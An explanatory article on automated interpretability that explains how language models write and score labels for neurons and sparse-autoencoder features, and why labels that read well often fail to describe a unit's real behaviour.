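# Machine-written labels for neurons and learned features: how they are made, tested and found unfaithful

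## What a label claims about a neuron or feature

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to describe, in plain language, what the internal parts of a neural network respond to and what they do. Because developers train a large language model on text rather than setting its internal numbers by hand, they cannot look up what those numbers stand for. OpenAI, which published an early version of the method in 2023, pointed out that a model's outputs alone might not reveal that it relies on biased heuristics or engages in deception. In that work, GPT-4 wrote a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Other groups have since extended the practice to millions of components. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its descriptions scored poorly, and later work found frequent errors even among the best-scoring ones. To understand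 how a description can read well and still be wrong, we need to know exactly what it claims.

### Units and their labels

The *subject model* is the model under study. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A *neuron* is, roughly, one fixed position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position. The neuron *fires* at a token when its activation is above zero, or above a threshold the researcher states.

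Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the announcement of a public set of interpretability tools, reports that neurons are active for many unrelated things. Researchers had at first hoped that each neuron would match one recognisable concept. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives superposition as a leading explanation, meaning that models learn to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

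A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, meant to undo the mixing. Researchers train it to rebuild the subject model's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define the reconstruction in a form that comes down to this:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations at one token, b is a constant offset, each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and each f is a non-negative number giving the strength of its direction at this token. The dictionary has far more directions than x has numbers. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the number of f's above zero, so almost all of them are zero at any one token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used SAEs in which fewer than 60 f's were above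 zero at a time.

Each dictionary entry is a *feature*, with activation f and direction d. McDougall and colleagues prefer "latent", because "feature" also refers to the concepts that researchers suppose the subject model itself represents. Their caution is sensible, because Google DeepMind describes it only as a hope that an SAE recovers the features the model really uses.

Nobody tells an SAE which features to look for, so the features it finds have no names, and there are many of them. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) went up to 34 million features on the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 have between about 16,000 and a million features each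 and cover every layer of five models. No team of people can read examples for all of these features. Paulo and colleagues estimate that having a language model do it costs $200 per million features.

The *explainer* is a model that reads passages on which a unit (a neuron or a feature) fires and writes a *label*, a phrase or sentence describing what the passages have in common. Papers also call a label an explanation, a description or an interpretation. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, one feature of the model GPT-2 Small has the label "references and citations in academic writing", which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote. A *scorer* is a language model that uses the label to predict how the unit behaves on some text, so that researchers can compare the prediction with the unit's actual behavior. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in a set of teaching notes titled *Automated Interpretability*,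 call the scorer the simulator, which is OpenAI's term.

### Plausible labels and faithful labels

Checking that a label fits the examples it was written from establishes little about the unit. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, explain why by separating two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An interpretation is plausible when it convinces people, and faithful when it accurately reflects how the model reasons. They were discussing explanations of a model's decisions, but the distinction also applies to single units. A label is *plausible* if it convinces a reader who sees it with the examples the explainer used, and *faithful* if it correctly describes the unit's behaviour on inputs and outputs that were not used to write it.

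Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures only how plausible an explanation is, since people who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it. They also argue that explanations can improve users' work without being faithful to the model. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

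One feature of Claude 3 Sonnet is known as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and Anthropic describes it as firing on mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek and other languages. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the text this one fires on has nothing to do with the bridge. These observations can both be true, since mentions of the bridge may reliably activate the feature and still account for a small share of its activations. A reader who looks only at the strongest examples can't tell whether this is the case.

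Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" because every interpretation simplifies the model and so will differ from it on some input. They prefer to ask how faithful an interpretation is, for which model and task, and over which region of inputs. For a label, the practical equivalent is an error rate on a stated kind of text.

### The input claim and the output claim

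A label such as "years between 2000 and 2003" is usually an *input claim*, meaning that the unit fires on all the inputs the label describes and no others. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) defines this precisely. The label stands for a set of strings ("2000", "2003", "the year before 2002" and so on), and the claim is that, for every input in a test collection, the neuron's activation is above zero if and only if the input belongs to the set. The full set is infinite because there are endless ways to refer to a year, so any real test can use only a finite sample. Huang and colleagues remark that such explanations often need explanations of their own; here, for example, "between" may or may not include the end years.

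Even a true input claim leaves out what the unit does once it has fired. OpenAI gave the standard example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences. The label "full stops" fits both, and a test that covers only where the neuron fires cannot distinguish them, but interfering with the neuron could. If a researcher forces it on in the middle of a sentence, a capital-letter neuron should immediately make a capitalised word more likely. A sentence counter might change nothing until the model used the count, for instance when a user has asked for exactly three sentences.

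This second kind of statement, an *output claim*, is that changing the unit changes the model's output in the way the label describes. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly divides labelling methods into input-based and output-based. The two claims can require quite different labels. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) presents a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competitive finance and business, but amplifying it pushes the model towards the concept of war. Both claims are needed to understand it as a feature that promotes "war" in contexts where people write of trade wars and bidding wars.

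Sometimes only a feature's inputs or only its effect on the output can be described briefly. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. It fires where the next word is likely to concern reputation. To describe those texts, an explainer would have to approximate Gemma's computation up to that point.

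Huang and colleagues connect the two claims with an older distinction between information that a unit *encodes* and information that the model *uses*. A neuron encodes the presence of a year if an observer can work out from its activation whether the text mentions one. The model uses that information if its later computation depends on the activation. A neuron could track years while the later layers get the year from somewhere else, in which case editing that neuron would not change the model's behavior.

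Even if changing a feature affects the output, this does not prove that the model uses that feature, because an artificial change can work through a route that the model does not normally take. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, illustrates this with sentiment. A feature may predict the sentiment of a text, let somebody steer the sentiment of the output, or carry the model's own decision about sentiment, and each of these needs its own test.

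### Too broad and too narrow

An input claim is wrong if the label covers inputs that don't activate the unit or misses inputs that do. *Precision* is the share of inputs covered by the label that activate the unit. *Recall* is the share of inputs activating the unit that the label covers.

Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001", which is too broad. If the test texts mention the two years equally often, the label's precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. The label "the year 2000" would be too narrow for a neuron that fires equally on all four years from 2000 to 2003. On a test with equal numbers of each year, its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.25. Both labels would look right if the only examples shown were sentences about the year 2000.

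The figures depend on both the label and the test texts. If mentions of 2000 outnumber mentions of 2001 by a hundred to one, the precision of the broad label rises to 0.99, even though the label and the neuron are unchanged.

Real labels often cover text that doesn't activate the neuron and also miss text that does. A GPT-2 neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one of Huang and colleagues' test sentences but not on "Thursday" in another. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Across 300 labels that had scored well by OpenAI's own measure, Huang and colleagues found an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50.

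### Why a short phrase may fail

A short label for a polysemantic unit has to be either too narrow or too broad. For the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean, the label "academic citations" leaves out most of what activates it. A phrase general enough to cover all four would also cover a lot of text that doesn't activate the neuron. A list would do better, but Paulo and colleagues, for example, instruct their explainer to be concise and to describe what the examples have in common, and these four have almost nothing in common. OpenAI also raised the possibility that a neuron represents a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for.

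SAE features ease the problem, and their labels scored well above those of neurons in tests by Paulo and colleagues. But SAE features have irregularities of their own. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe *splitting*, where one concept spreads over several features, and *absorption*, where a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. The broader feature then does not activate in cases that its label plainly covers.

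Labels also differ in how specific their wording is. One label published by Paulo and colleagues, "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", is easy to check against a new sentence. Another covers nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts", and it is hard to think of a noun it would exclude. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) argues that labels in free prose can be vague and inconsistent, and proposes replacing them with a structured notation.

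### What people do with labels

The least demanding use of a label is browsing. Visitors to Neuronpedia can search the labels of a model's features and open the ones that interest them. A poor label does little harm to a visitor who opens the feature, because the site also displays the passages on which it fires. A worse problem is that a feature whose label omits half of what it responds to will not turn up in a search for that half, and the visitor will not know it is missing.

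Detecting content requires more of a label. Suppose a company wants an alarm whenever a feature labeled "insults" fires. It relies on the input claim in both directions, and the label's precision becomes the alarm's recall and vice versa. If the label has low precision, the feature is silent on some insults and the alarm misses them. If the label has low recall, the feature often fires on other things, which causes false alarms. The output claim does not matter for this use.

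For steering and editing a model, the output claim matters most. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a research demo that stayed online for 24 hours, let the public talk to a model steered with the bridge feature. The demo's behaviour is evidence of how the feature affects output, but not of how often it fires on text unrelated to bridges. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that labels for steering should describe outputs. For example, someone who turned down their business-and-war feature to reduce talk of finance would mainly reduce talk of war.

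Auditing is the most demanding use of a label. Huang and colleagues list safety assessment and bias detection among the uses that labels might one day support, and OpenAI named detecting safety problems as an eventual aim, with a long way to go before the technique could reveal dishonesty. An auditor may well want to argue that the model was not deceiving anyone because the "deception" feature did not fire. That argument requires a feature that fires on every case of deception, and splitting and absorption give reason to doubt that any single feature does. An auditor who also claims that a feature caused a decision needs evidence that the model uses the feature. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation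 may be the worst case there, because it has legal consequences. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who grade the evidence for different claims about features, consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. For stronger support, they ask for tests on hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the activating ones but should not activate the feature.

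## Writing a label from activating examples

Before an explainer can write a label, researchers have to decide which corpus to use, which passages to pick from it, how long to make them and how to mark the tokens on which the neuron or feature fires. Each decision can introduce its own kind of error into the label.

### The 2023 pipeline

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) published OpenAI's procedure for labeling GPT-2 neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) reused the code and described its steps in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they kept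 the five excerpts that contained its highest activations. Each label therefore rests on 320 of the 3.84 million tokens they ran, or about one in 12,000.

The explainer, GPT-4, received the excerpts as a list with one token per line, each followed by a tab and its activation. The prompt also contained worked examples of other neurons with their labels. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of the new neuron.

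Lee and colleagues objected that this format takes four times as many tokens as the original text and is hard for a person to follow. They tried showing each excerpt as ordinary text, either with square brackets around the strongly activating tokens or with a list of those tokens underneath. The version with the list cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. Five of them then rated labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average rating rose from 3.49 for the original format to 4.31 for text with a list. With GPT-4 the ratings were 4.37 and 4.40, a difference well within the margin of error, so the format seems to matter mainly when the explainer is weak.

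The last step is to store the label. Neuronpedia still offers the 2023 method, under the name *oai_token-act-pair*, with newer explainers such as GPT-4o, and displays each label with the method and model that produced it. The stored text may not be a description of the unit. For unit 1950 of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia displays a sentence generated by GPT-4 Turbo about having too little information to determine the behaviour of "neuron 4". The page lists no scores for this label.

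### Forty excerpts per feature

Paulo and colleagues built their pipeline for SAE features and used more text. They ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public text collection, through the subject model 256 tokens at a time and recorded which features fired on which tokens.

Even this was too little for some features. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30% of the features in each layer fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. Both the length of the stretches and the choice of corpus contributed. The share that never fired was only 5% with stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, and 1% with short stretches from the Pile, a collection closer to the SAE's training data. This method cannot label a feature that never fires, and the label for a feature that rarely fires depends on the few passages in the corpus that happen to activate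 it.

For each remaining feature, the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. Double angle brackets marked the tokens on which the feature fired, and a line after each excerpt gave their activations. In one worked example in the prompt, the brackets surrounded "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the label was "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

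Paulo and colleagues tested variations of this design on more than 500 features. A scorer used each label to judge which passages activate the feature (detection) and whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate it (fuzzing). Random labels got a median accuracy of 0.51 on both tests.

Most variations made little difference. Going from 10 excerpts to 40 raised median fuzzing accuracy from 0.73 to 0.76, and 60 excerpts gave 0.75. Leaving out the activation values lowered accuracy by about 0.01. Asking the explainer to reason step by step did not improve it significantly. In a July 2024 post about an earlier version of the pipeline, the research group EleutherAI reported that such reasoning led explainers to focus on irrelevant information and write vaguer labels.

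A better explainer did not help much either. Labels by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human all scored 0.75 or 0.76 on fuzzing, although the human labelled only 100 features and did better than both models on two other measures. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people. If models now write labels nearly as well as people, as the fuzzing scores suggest, much of the remaining error must come from the units themselves or from the excerpts in the prompt.

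### The strongest passages or the whole range

Bills and colleagues showed the explainer only the excerpts with the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues compared this method with two others. One draws excerpts at random from all those that activate the feature. The other sorts those excerpts by activation, divides them into equal groups and draws the same number from each. Paulo and colleagues tested every label on 100 excerpts that activate the feature, ten from each decile of its activation range, and 100 that do not. The table gives the median accuracy, with the range of the middle half of features in brackets.

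| Excerpts given to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 (0.64–0.83) | 0.72 (0.62–0.82) |
| Random from all activating passages | 0.76 (0.68–0.86) | 0.74 (0.62–0.84) |
| Equal numbers from each group | 0.77 (0.69–0.87) | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) |

These differences are small compared with the variation between features, but the medians combine two opposing effects. Labels written from the strongest excerpts were better at ruling out passages that did not activate the feature, but worse at recognising passages that activated it weakly. Their accuracy fell most in the lowest deciles. Labels written from wider samples also lost accuracy there, but less.

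Two features illustrate the two errors. For the first, the explainer used the strongest excerpts to write a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, whether physical, chemical or digital. Excerpts from the whole range showed that the feature also fires on "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The wider label scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrow one. For the second feature, the strongest excerpts gave the better label, which was about food, leftovers and eating and scored 0.89 on both tests. Excerpts from the whole range gave a vague label about tokens near prepositions, articles and possessive words. It scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, little better than a random label.

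The comparison slightly favours wide sampling, because the test passages also came from the whole range. EleutherAI found the same pattern on GPT-2 and attributed the higher scores to this match. Writing a label from the strongest passages and then testing it on the strongest passages creates a worse bias, because a label like "buffers" then looks nearly complete. Paulo and colleagues criticise existing evaluations for doing this.

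Whether a label should cover weak activations is debatable. EleutherAI observed that they tend to be less related to what the feature seems to represent. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* likewise reports that some features have spurious activations, unrelated to the concept those features usually seem to encode. If weak activations are mostly noise, a label written from the strongest excerpts may describe the feature better, but it would still be a false input claim for anyone who counts every activation above zero. Publishing the label with the activation level above which it holds would remove most of this conflict. The buffer feature is some reason for caution about treating weak activations as noise, because "Buffy" looks more like a second thing the feature responds to.

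### What a short excerpt leaves out

A feature might fire on "she" only when the text named the woman several hundred tokens earlier. A 32-token excerpt would omit the name, so the natural label would be "the word 'she'". Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to fail on such features and left them for later work, because longer excerpts would mean either showing fewer of them or paying for a stronger explainer. When they varied the excerpt length, the scores hardly changed. This supports their view that 32 tokens are enough for most features, but a median score would not show whether a minority need more.

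Explainers can also overlook context that is in the excerpt. While working on the 2023 pipeline with Bills and colleagues, Leo Gao found what they call the "don't stop" neuron and was the first in the group to notice that the labels were too broad. EleutherAI discusses a similar feature, which fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad for it, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. An explainer can easily choose the broad label because every excerpt has brackets around "stop" and the prompt has no examples of "stop" where the feature doesn't fire.

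EleutherAI has a check for such cases that takes little compute. It puts a token that activates the feature among 19 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and tests whether the feature still fires. If it does, a label that names only the token is probably right. Many features in the early layers of GPT-2 passed this test. The "stop" feature should fail it, since "don't" or "won't" would rarely appear in front of "stop" among random tokens.

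### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The choice of corpus can change a label completely. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, with people as the explainers. BERT is an older language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and each position in the list counts as one neuron. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through it from four sources: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

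The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were all questions about the meaning of a song. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a dogfight in the Battle of Britain or a band signing a new contract. In the top sentences from the novels, characters pulled out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Anyone using only one of these sources would have written a clear and confident label, but the label would have been different for each source.

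To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. Some sets held the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron. Others held the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction, an arbitrary weighted mix of all the neurons that nobody would expect to stand for a concept. The rest held sentences picked at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the randomly picked sets. Across the four sources, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

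The result for random directions is more troubling, because if people find a theme in the top sentences for a random direction as often as they do for a neuron, finding a theme is no evidence that the neuron represents it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, each source occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences from one source have little to do with those from another. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction will often share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. Annotators' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

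Some of BERT's neurons did track something in all four sources, however. Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted how often particular words occurred at different levels of a neuron's activation. Within a single source, the count rose or fell steadily with activation for between 23% and 30% of the pairs of neuron and word. Only 1.9% of pairs behaved this way in all four sources. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of the regularities found in one source disappeared when the others were added.

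The experiment covered whole-sentence activations from BERT's last layer, with an informal look at two earlier layers, and included no SAE features. Paulo and colleagues report that their choice of corpus mattered little, with a median detection score of 0.74 on RedPajama and 0.76 on the Pile. This does not settle whether the corpus affects the labels SAE features receive, because both corpora are broad, unlike a set of Quora questions, and the comparison covers only median scores. A feature could receive a different label from each corpus, and both labels could score well.

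### Why a wrong label still reads well

Paulo and colleagues prompt the explainer to describe what the examples have in common, let it ignore uninformative examples, and tell it not to list possible interpretations. An explainer that follows these instructions will return one short phrase even when the examples have two unrelated themes or none.

Neuronpedia has a record of an explainer's reasoning about one such unit. The explainer calls the top texts "diverse" and lists medical research, a question about a zip archive, a shooting competition and a person's name. It still proposes a "common thread" of introductory tokens or abbreviations and whatever usually follows them, a description that would fit a large part of all written text.

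In another Neuronpedia record, the explainer's label refers to the openings of famous titles, such as *The Silence of the Lambs*. The explainer's prompt included a list of tokens whose probability the unit raises, which is evidence about the label's claim about output. The list contains "of", which would fit a title, but also "Sincerely" and the Spanish "quiero".

A person who checks a label usually looks at the same kind of passages that the explainer received, such as the top activations on a Neuronpedia page. They can notice if the label doesn't fit those passages, but not if the passages are unrepresentative of what activates the neuron or feature.

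Lee and colleagues' results indicate that labels can seem plausible to people yet predict activations poorly. Human raters who saw displays of each neuron's activations gave GPT-4's labels an average of about 4.3 out of 5. OpenAI had already found these neurons relatively easy to explain. When a scorer used such labels to predict activations for a sample of neurons chosen by the same rule, its predictions had an average correlation of only about 0.22 with the real values. The low correlation may be partly due to the scorer, GPT-3.5, which was weaker than the GPT-4 that OpenAI had used.

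Testing a label's predictions on new passages can also expose themes that only seem to be there. Paulo and colleagues labelled the features of an untrained SAE, whose weights were random, and the labels scored 0.55 on fuzzing, compared with 0.76 for a trained SAE. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators, who read only the sentences with the strongest activations, could not tell neurons from random directions.

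### A pipeline from 2026

Recent pipelines correct some of these faults. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) labelled the SAE features of a Gemma 2 2B-based detector of machine-written text. They built a simple classifier from the features whose labels predicted activations well, so that people could inspect its decisions.

One procedure for writing a label sorts documents into bands by the feature's highest activation in each, and adds a band of documents in which the feature does not activate. It draws ten documents from across the bands and cuts each down to a snippet around the token with the highest activation. Angle brackets mark every token whose activation exceeds 10% of the feature's maximum. The explainer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, receives the snippets grouped by band and writes a label of at most 20 words.

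The bands address the narrow labels that come from using only the strongest excerpts, and the silent documents give the explainer some evidence of where the feature does not fire. Many of the resulting labels are concrete enough for anyone to check, such as "the word 'thorough'" or "double colons following bolded markdown section headers". A drawback of the 10% threshold is that tokens with weaker activations appear without brackets, just like tokens on which the feature does not fire.

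Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that their labels still tend to be too broad, and give the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears in the corpus without "Hello" before it, the explainer will probably write "the word 'Tom'", and this label will get a perfect score on any test drawn from the same corpus. Better sampling from that corpus cannot prevent the error.

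In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some of the labels into exact search patterns, then compared the matches with the feature's real activations. About half of the labels were essentially perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. As remedies, they suggest choosing passages that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, and generating new text for cases the corpus lacks.

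## Scoring a label by simulating the unit

To find out whether a label is too broad or too narrow, researchers need to use it to predict the neuron's activations on new passages. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 make these predictions and called the process simulation. If the predictions resemble the real activations, the label must contain some correct information about the neuron.

### From a label to a number

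The scorer receives the label and some excerpts that the explainer has not seen. Without access to the real activations, it predicts an activation for each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers then run the same excerpts through the subject model and calculate how well the predictions correlate with the real values.

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) reproduced OpenAI's prediction step with a smaller model. The prompt contains the whole excerpt with a blank where each activation should be. For each blank, the scorer assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the prediction is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. For example, probabilities of 50% for 0, 30% for 8 and 20% for 10 give a prediction of 4.4. The scorer doesn't generate any text, so it can process an excerpt in a single pass.

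This only works if researchers can see the scorer's probabilities. OpenAI's public interface did not provide them for GPT-4, so Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as their scorer. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) avoids the need for probabilities by having Gemini Flash write its predictions as a list of numbers.

The score is the Pearson correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

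Here aᵢ is the unit's real activation at token i, sᵢ is the simulated activation, and ā and s̄ are their averages. The sums are over all tokens in all the excerpts. The score is 1 if the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and negative if the simulated activations tend to be high where the real ones are low.

Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change the correlation r. The scorer can therefore use a scale from 0 to 10 however large the unit's activations get. Uneven distortions lower the score. In Chen's example, real activations of 0, 1 and 2 and predictions of 0, 1 and 4 have a correlation of 0.96.

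### Five strong excerpts and five random ones

Huang and colleagues report that OpenAI used *top-and-random sampling* to calculate each neuron's score. It took ten excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training corpus, five that contained some of the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random.

Atkinson and Feucht give two reasons for top-and-random scoring. First, neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain few activations or none. If the neuron has the same activation at every token, the scoring formula divides by zero and gives no score. Second, a polysemantic neuron may have no short label that predicts its behaviour on ordinary text. Bills and colleagues wanted to know whether their method would work if polysemanticity were solved, so they reported top-and-random scores alongside scores on random text. The top-and-random scores were more encouraging.

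Both reasons are sensible, but as a result half the test excerpts come from a tiny, unusual part of the corpus.

### What a score of 0.8 means

OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, which it took to mean that, according to GPT-4, the labels account for most of the neurons' top-activating behaviour. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or roughly one neuron in 180. A correlation of 0.8 means that the predictions, after the best rescaling, account for 64% of the variance in the real activations (0.8 squared). That figure applies only to the test excerpts, half of which OpenAI selected for their strong activations. OpenAI said most of these high-scoring neurons were not very interesting. Lee and colleagues found that the thousand highest-scoring neurons were mostly in GPT-2 XL's early layers.

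Most labels score far lower. Chen sampled 400 neurons from OpenAI's release and found an average score of 0.160. In their notes, Atkinson and Feucht give an average of 0.147 for layer 10 and report that scores fall in deeper layers and in larger subject models. Scores are low partly because single neurons are hard to describe. Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for directions (weighted mixes of neurons) whose activations GPT-4 could predict from a label, and those they found averaged 0.718. However, they optimised the directions for this score, so any weakness in the score could also have raised that average.

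A low score can also result from the scorer rather than the label. Chen gave the same labels and excerpts to two other scorers. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text, averaged 0.197, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.125. When Chen shuffled the labels among the neurons, Jev's average dropped to 0.017. The score therefore depends heavily on the label but also on the model that reads it, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same model.

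Researchers can use simulation with a fixed scorer to compare ways of writing labels. Lee and colleagues compared four simplified explainer prompts with OpenAI's original. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the original prompt scored 0.172 on average, and the best new one, which presented the plain text with a list of tokens, scored 0.212. With GPT-4, all five prompts averaged between 0.168 and 0.175, and the differences were not significant.

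Half of this comparison used neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's release, yet GPT-4's new labels for them averaged only about 0.22. Chance probably contributed to the drop, along with the weaker scorer. A score based on ten excerpts is noisy, so neurons chosen for high scores will include some whose excerpts happened to suit their labels.

### The "don't stop" neuron

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that a label covering every "stop" gets a high score for a neuron that fires only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop".

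A simplified version of the test shows why. Suppose the neuron either fires on an excerpt (1) or does not (0), and the label, "the word 'stop'", predicts 1 for any excerpt containing that word.

| Excerpts | Neuron | Prediction from the label |
|---|---|---|
| Five with "don't stop" or "can't stop" | 1 | 1 |
| Five random ones without "stop" | 0 | 0 |
| Five with "stop" in other phrases | 0 | 1 |

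The first two rows make up a typical top-and-random test. Every prediction in them is right, so the correlation and the label's precision are both 1.

Adding the third row brings the total to 15 excerpts. The neuron fires on a third of them, and the label predicts firing on two thirds. The neuron's value and the prediction are both 1 on a third of the excerpts, so their covariance is 1/3 − (1/3 × 2/3) = 1/9. Each has a variance of 2/9, so the correlation is (1/9) / (2/9) = 0.5. Precision is also 0.5, because the neuron fires on only five of the ten excerpts that the label covers. Recall remains 1.

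The real procedure compares individual tokens and is more lenient. If every excerpt has 64 tokens, and each excerpt in the first and third rows contains "stop" once, the correlation over all 15 excerpts is about 0.71. The label's five mistakes lower the score less because the label correctly predicts no activation on nearly all the other tokens.

### How often random excerpts reveal the error

One of the five random excerpts could in principle contain a "stop" on which the neuron does not fire. Huang and colleagues calculate how likely such a counterexample is for their example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001", where the counterexample is an excerpt that mentions 2001.

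Let p be the fraction of excerpts in the corpus that contain a counterexample. One random excerpt has none with probability 1 − p, and five have none with probability (1 − p)⁵. The chance that at least one of the five contains a counterexample is therefore

1 − (1 − p)⁵

which is close to 5p when p is small. If p is 0.1%, the chance is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, a label with no other faults gets a perfect score. The five strongest excerpts are unlikely to help, because they were chosen for containing "2000" and would mention 2001 only by coincidence.

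A label may still score above OpenAI's threshold of 0.8 when the test finds a counterexample. In the simplified version of the test, with one value per excerpt, one counterexample among the five random excerpts lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.82. Two would lower it to 0.65, but if 0.1% of random excerpts are counterexamples, two or more will turn up only about once in 100,000 tests. A test would need about 700 random excerpts to have an even chance of including a counterexample, and about 3,000 to have a 95% chance.

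Such rare errors matter because the neuron may fire even more rarely. Suppose that 0.1% of excerpts contain "stop" in a phrase that leaves the neuron silent, and that the neuron fires on 0.005%. The label then wrongly predicts that the neuron fires 20 times for every time it is right, so its precision on ordinary text is below 5%. It would still get a perfect score on 99.5% of top-and-random tests. Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as SAEs grow, because their features become sparser and more specific.

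Gao and colleagues say that the score depends disproportionately on recall, which is true of recall on the strongest excerpts. But five random excerpts are unlikely to include a neuron's weaker activations or the less common things it responds to. This may be why labels that scored at least 0.8 had low recall as well as low precision when Huang and colleagues tested them on new sentences.

### The formula or the sample

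The problem seems to lie in how inputs are sampled rather than in the correlation formula. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the formula on data that already recorded which inputs contained each concept, so a scorer's mistakes could not affect the result. For each unit, they took the concept that described it best and randomly marked extra inputs as containing it, until about half of all the marked inputs were false positives. Any sound score should then fall. The correlation fell by at least 0.001 for 99.9% of units when calculated on uniformly sampled inputs, but for only 60% when calculated on 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones.

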